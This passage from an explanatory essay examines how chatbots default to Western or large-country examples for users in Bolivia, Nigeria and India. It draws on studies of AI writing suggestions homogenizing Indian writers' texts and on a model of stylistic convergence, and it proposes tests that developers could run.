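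On factual questions, Bolivia's disadvantage is probably moderate. Mexico has roughly ten times as many people, but Mor-Lan and colleagues' scores rise only slowly with population. Individual countries can still be far from the trend. On leisure and culture, the subject with the largest imbalance, scores were 0.69 away from neutral on average.

Efforts to adapt models to Spanish speakers can still miss Bolivians. According to *Population Fidelity* (2026), the "Spanish" training data in an earlier project, CultureLLM, combined survey answers from Mexico and Argentina, so a model trained on it learns a mixture of the two countries' answers. Latam-GPT may be more useful, though it is unknown whether it names Bolivia more often. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) describes it as a version of Llama 3.1 70B with further pretraining on 300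 billion tokens of Spanish, English and Portuguese text, much of it from Latin American countries.

If the Hausa speaker asked 60 questions in Hausa, about 31 of the answers would be about a country where Hausa is official, and Japan and the United States together would come up less than once. But the judge would find no country in 19 of the answers. A bilingual Nigerian therefore has to choose between English answers, which are rarely about Nigeria, and Hausa answers, which are often local but may not be usable.

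Figures on how many people are in each position are incomplete. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that India is one of the largest markets and that people aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of messages there. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that use deepened in more countries during the first quarter. Comparable figures for Nigeria and Bolivia are harder to find.

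Language statistics can't fill the gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* classifies users by the language they write in most often, so a Nigerian who writes mostly in English and sometimes in Hausa is grouped with English users in the United States. The published series also covers only languages with at least a million active users.

### What happens when people write with AI suggestions

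Counts of countries don't show whether the answers change what people think or write. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues state that they didn't test effects on real uses. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), presented at the CHI conference in 2025.

The experiment included 60 Indians and 58 Americans, recruited online, who had all lived their whole lives in their own country. Each person wrote three short texts in English about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the rest wrote alone. The suggestions were at most ten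 words long, and writers could accept them by pressing Tab. The instructions to GPT-4o gave the topic but no country.

The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. The researchers treat these suggestions as a Western bias, although sushi is Japanese. The first celebrity the model suggested to Indian writers was never the one they ended up writing about.

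Agarwal and colleagues found that the average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both had suggestions. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the writer's country, which was right for 90.6% of the texts written alone and 83.5% of those written with suggestions. For the leave requests, which don't mention foods or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the writers who had suggestions, so their leave requests contained little that helped the classifier identify their country.

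Some of this convergence would happen with any shared assistant, whatever its culture, because people in different countries who accept phrases from the same source will write more alike. Texts also became more alike within each country. To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared the texts each group wrote with suggestions to those the other group wrote without them. Suggestions moved Indian texts towards unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts towards unassisted Indian ones by 0.12. The Indian participants also took more of their text from the suggestions (53%, compared with 42% for the Americans), which could explain part of the difference.

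The results are less certain than the statistics suggest. The tests of similarity treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although they all come from the same 118 people. The researchers also report that Indians had to modify suggestions more often, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%. But they tested this difference on 100 resamplings of the same data as if each were a new observation, and chance could easily produce a gap of four points.

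The writers' choice of subject changed little. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose Christmas as their favourite festival (12.5%), as did five of the 36 who wrote with suggestions (13.9%). Sushi appeared in three essays written with suggestions and in none written without them. Without suggestions, 54% wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 44% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

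The clearer change was in how people described things from home. One participant writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. A text written with suggestions described family gatherings, new clothes and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would fit almost any holiday. Essays about biryani lost regional details and gained words such as "rich" and "aromatic". Counting countries would not detect this change, because all of these texts are about India.

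The suggestions also had a benefit. Indians finished each text 35% faster and Americans 30% faster, with no significant difference between the two reductions.

The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from GPT-4o's defaults, because nobody received suggestions designed for Indian writers. It also covered a single session, so it can't show whether people keep the style when they next write alone.

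### The feared feedback loop

If assistants change how people write, the new text may end up in the training data of later models. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, describe a loop in which models favour common patterns, people absorb them, and human language becomes more uniform. Cultural examples could spread the same way. A chatbot's answer about a Japanese festival could shape a blog post or school essay, which could then become part of the next model's pretraining text.

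Researchers have observed parts of this loop separately. Models' answers concentrate on a few countries, and AI suggestions changed Indian writers' texts in the short term. Sourati and colleagues also cite evidence that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and that models trained on synthetic text become less varied. The change in style fits the theory, but people's habits can change for other reasons, and style is not the same as choice of country. No study appears to have followed a preference for Japan through the whole loop. A shorter route needs no human writers, since developers already train models on answers from earlier chatbots.

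A mathematical model from July 2026 shows what the loop could do in theory. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, represent each writer's style as a set of frequencies, for instance how often the writer uses certain words or constructions. At each step, the writer moves some way towards a target:

target = (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*

Here *r* is the style the writer prefers, *q* is the assistant's style, and λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

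Take two invented writers who differ in how often they open a formal email with "Respected Sir". One prefers to do so 80% of the time and the other 20%, while the assistant does it 10% of the time. With λ at 0.5, the equations give these long-run results:

| Type of assistant | First writer | Second writer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Shared, never retrained | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
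| Shared, retrained on both writers equally | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Personal, retrained half on its user and half on both writers | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Personal, retrained only on its user | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Retraining the shared assistant doesn't shrink the gap any further, contrary to the fear that each round would make the writing more alike. Instead, it moves the common style from the assistant's original 10% to the average of what the two writers prefer. If one group's text counts for more in retraining, the common style moves towards that group. It also moves towards people who conform less, because their writing stays closer to what they prefer. English speakers in rich countries would probably have more influence for both reasons if they publish more text and, like the Americans in the writing experiment, take less of it from the assistant.

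Personal assistants preserve differences to the extent that they learn from their own users. A Bolivian's assistant would pick up Bolivian usage over time, though the same process could also limit people to what they already know.

Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how far to conform. Conforming may be sensible for each writer, because it can make a text clearer and easier for an institution to accept. But writers don't count the value that others get from a distinctive voice, so the group can end up more uniform than is good for it.

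This theory covers how people write, not which countries they write about, and the researchers tested it with synthetic simulations rather than real writers. The result for retraining also assumes that people's preferred styles never change. If years of using an assistant changed those preferences, nothing in the equations would keep the two writers' styles from converging.

### Reasons to think the harm is small

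An answer about Japan doesn't imply that Japanese customs are the norm. A person in Lagos who asks about traditional dances and reads about a Japanese one still learns something true, and can ask again. Similar answers aren't always a fault either. Thejaswi and colleagues acknowledge that shared conventions make text easier to understand, and Sourati and colleagues accept that assistants can make communication more efficient and more positive in tone.

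The language of a question usually steers the answer to a country where that language is official, so most answers are not about Japan or the United States. Users who want an answer about a particular place can also name it, which largely fixed ChatGPT's answers in the Thanksgiving study.

People also ignore much of what a model suggests. Participants in the writing experiment accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, though they often kept typing before they could have read one. But some wrote about Diwali even though the model always suggested Christmas first.

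These are good reasons not to treat every Japanese example as harmful, but they apply less well to some of the people most affected. When a Nigerian or a Kenyan writes in English, the language doesn't steer answers towards their own country. Writing in Spanish or French often steers answers towards a larger country than the user's own. Users will name a place only if they realise the answer depends on it, which is obvious for a wedding custom but less so for a tax deadline or a tenant's rights.

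Some users also have no way to name a place. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people using writing tools built into email or a browser can't give the model instructions as they could in a chat. Only the company that runs such a tool can add the user's country to the system prompt, which is how Sarvam-M's suggestions were made Indian.

Small effects can also matter when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. One answer about Japan does little harm, but a country that chatbots almost never mention could plausibly lose readers, and perhaps visitors and customers, without any user noticing. Nobody appears to have measured this.

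### What developers publish and what they could test

Few published tests measure which country a chatbot assumes its user is in. The clearest example from a developer is LocQA, by Mor-Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google. The models tested include Google's own Gemini and Gemma, and the data are public, so any company can repeat the test. The paper argues that developers should treat a user's locale as separate from the user's language. OpenAI's adoption reports describe who uses ChatGPT, but not which countries its answers mention. Government tests of which country a chatbot assumes are even harder to find.

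Regional tests exist for other purposes, but they have gaps in the same places. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers safety and cultural sensitivity in ten country-language pairs and includes locally built models from nine of the countries. It pairs Spanish only with Spain and includes no country in Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa, so it covers none of the three users described above. LocQA includes Bolivia but no African language. Its rule of choosing countries with at least a million native speakers also suits Nigeria poorly, because most Nigerians who use English learned it as a second language.

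Before releasing a chatbot, a company could start by asking it CROQ's questions in the languages of its main markets, with and without the instruction to choose a place. It should report each country's share separately, since a single figure for how often answers in Spanish name Spanish-speaking countries would hide the difference between Mexico and Bolivia. One run of 1,320 questions can detect a preference as large as the one for Japan, but it measures small shares less precisely. A country with a true share of 2% could easily get from 16 to 36 mentions.

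Existing cultural tests can supply more questions. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes using a language model to delete the country from questions in BLEnD, one such test. For example, "What is a common snack for preschool kids in Algeria?" becomes "What is a common snack for preschool kids?" The option a model picks then shows which country it defaults to.

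To find out whether its own tuning caused a preference, a developer could adapt a method that Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, used for solutions to climate change. They wrote 64 versions of one request, collected 50 answers to each from 29 models, and sorted the solutions mentioned into 48 topics. For each topic, they then estimated how post-training changed its frequency:

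log-odds of a mention = baseline + effect of post-training + effect of model size + model family + wording of the request

Replacing the topics in Peter and colleagues' method with countries would show which countries tuning promotes or suppresses. Because the method uses many versions of the request, one odd phrasing wouldn't decide the result. Peter and colleagues don't assume that every loss is harmful, since tuning should also remove toxic or inaccurate answers. Their method needs a base model for comparison, so a company that only rents access to a model would have to compare successive releases instead.

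Test results should be reported separately for each language and subject. *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in several languages, recommends this over a single multilingual score, which can hide a failure in Hausa behind good results in German. It also reports that adding general web search doesn't reliably close gaps in cultural knowledge.

For factual questions, the most useful measure may be how often a chatbot gives an answer for the wrong country without naming that country. If a chatbot tells a Nigerian "in the United States, the deadline is 15 April", they can see the mistake and ask again, but they can't if it says only "the deadline is 15 April". Testers in Lagos, La Paz and Kano could ask the chatbot their own everyday questions and record whether it gave the local answer, asked where they were, gave another country's answer and named the country, or gave a foreign answer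 without naming the country.

Writing tools also need to be tested with people. A company could repeat the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in each of its markets and add a group that receives suggestions adapted to the country. It would need many more participants than the original experiment, because it takes about 390 writers in each group to reliably detect a fall from 54% to 44% in the share who write about a public figure from their own country.
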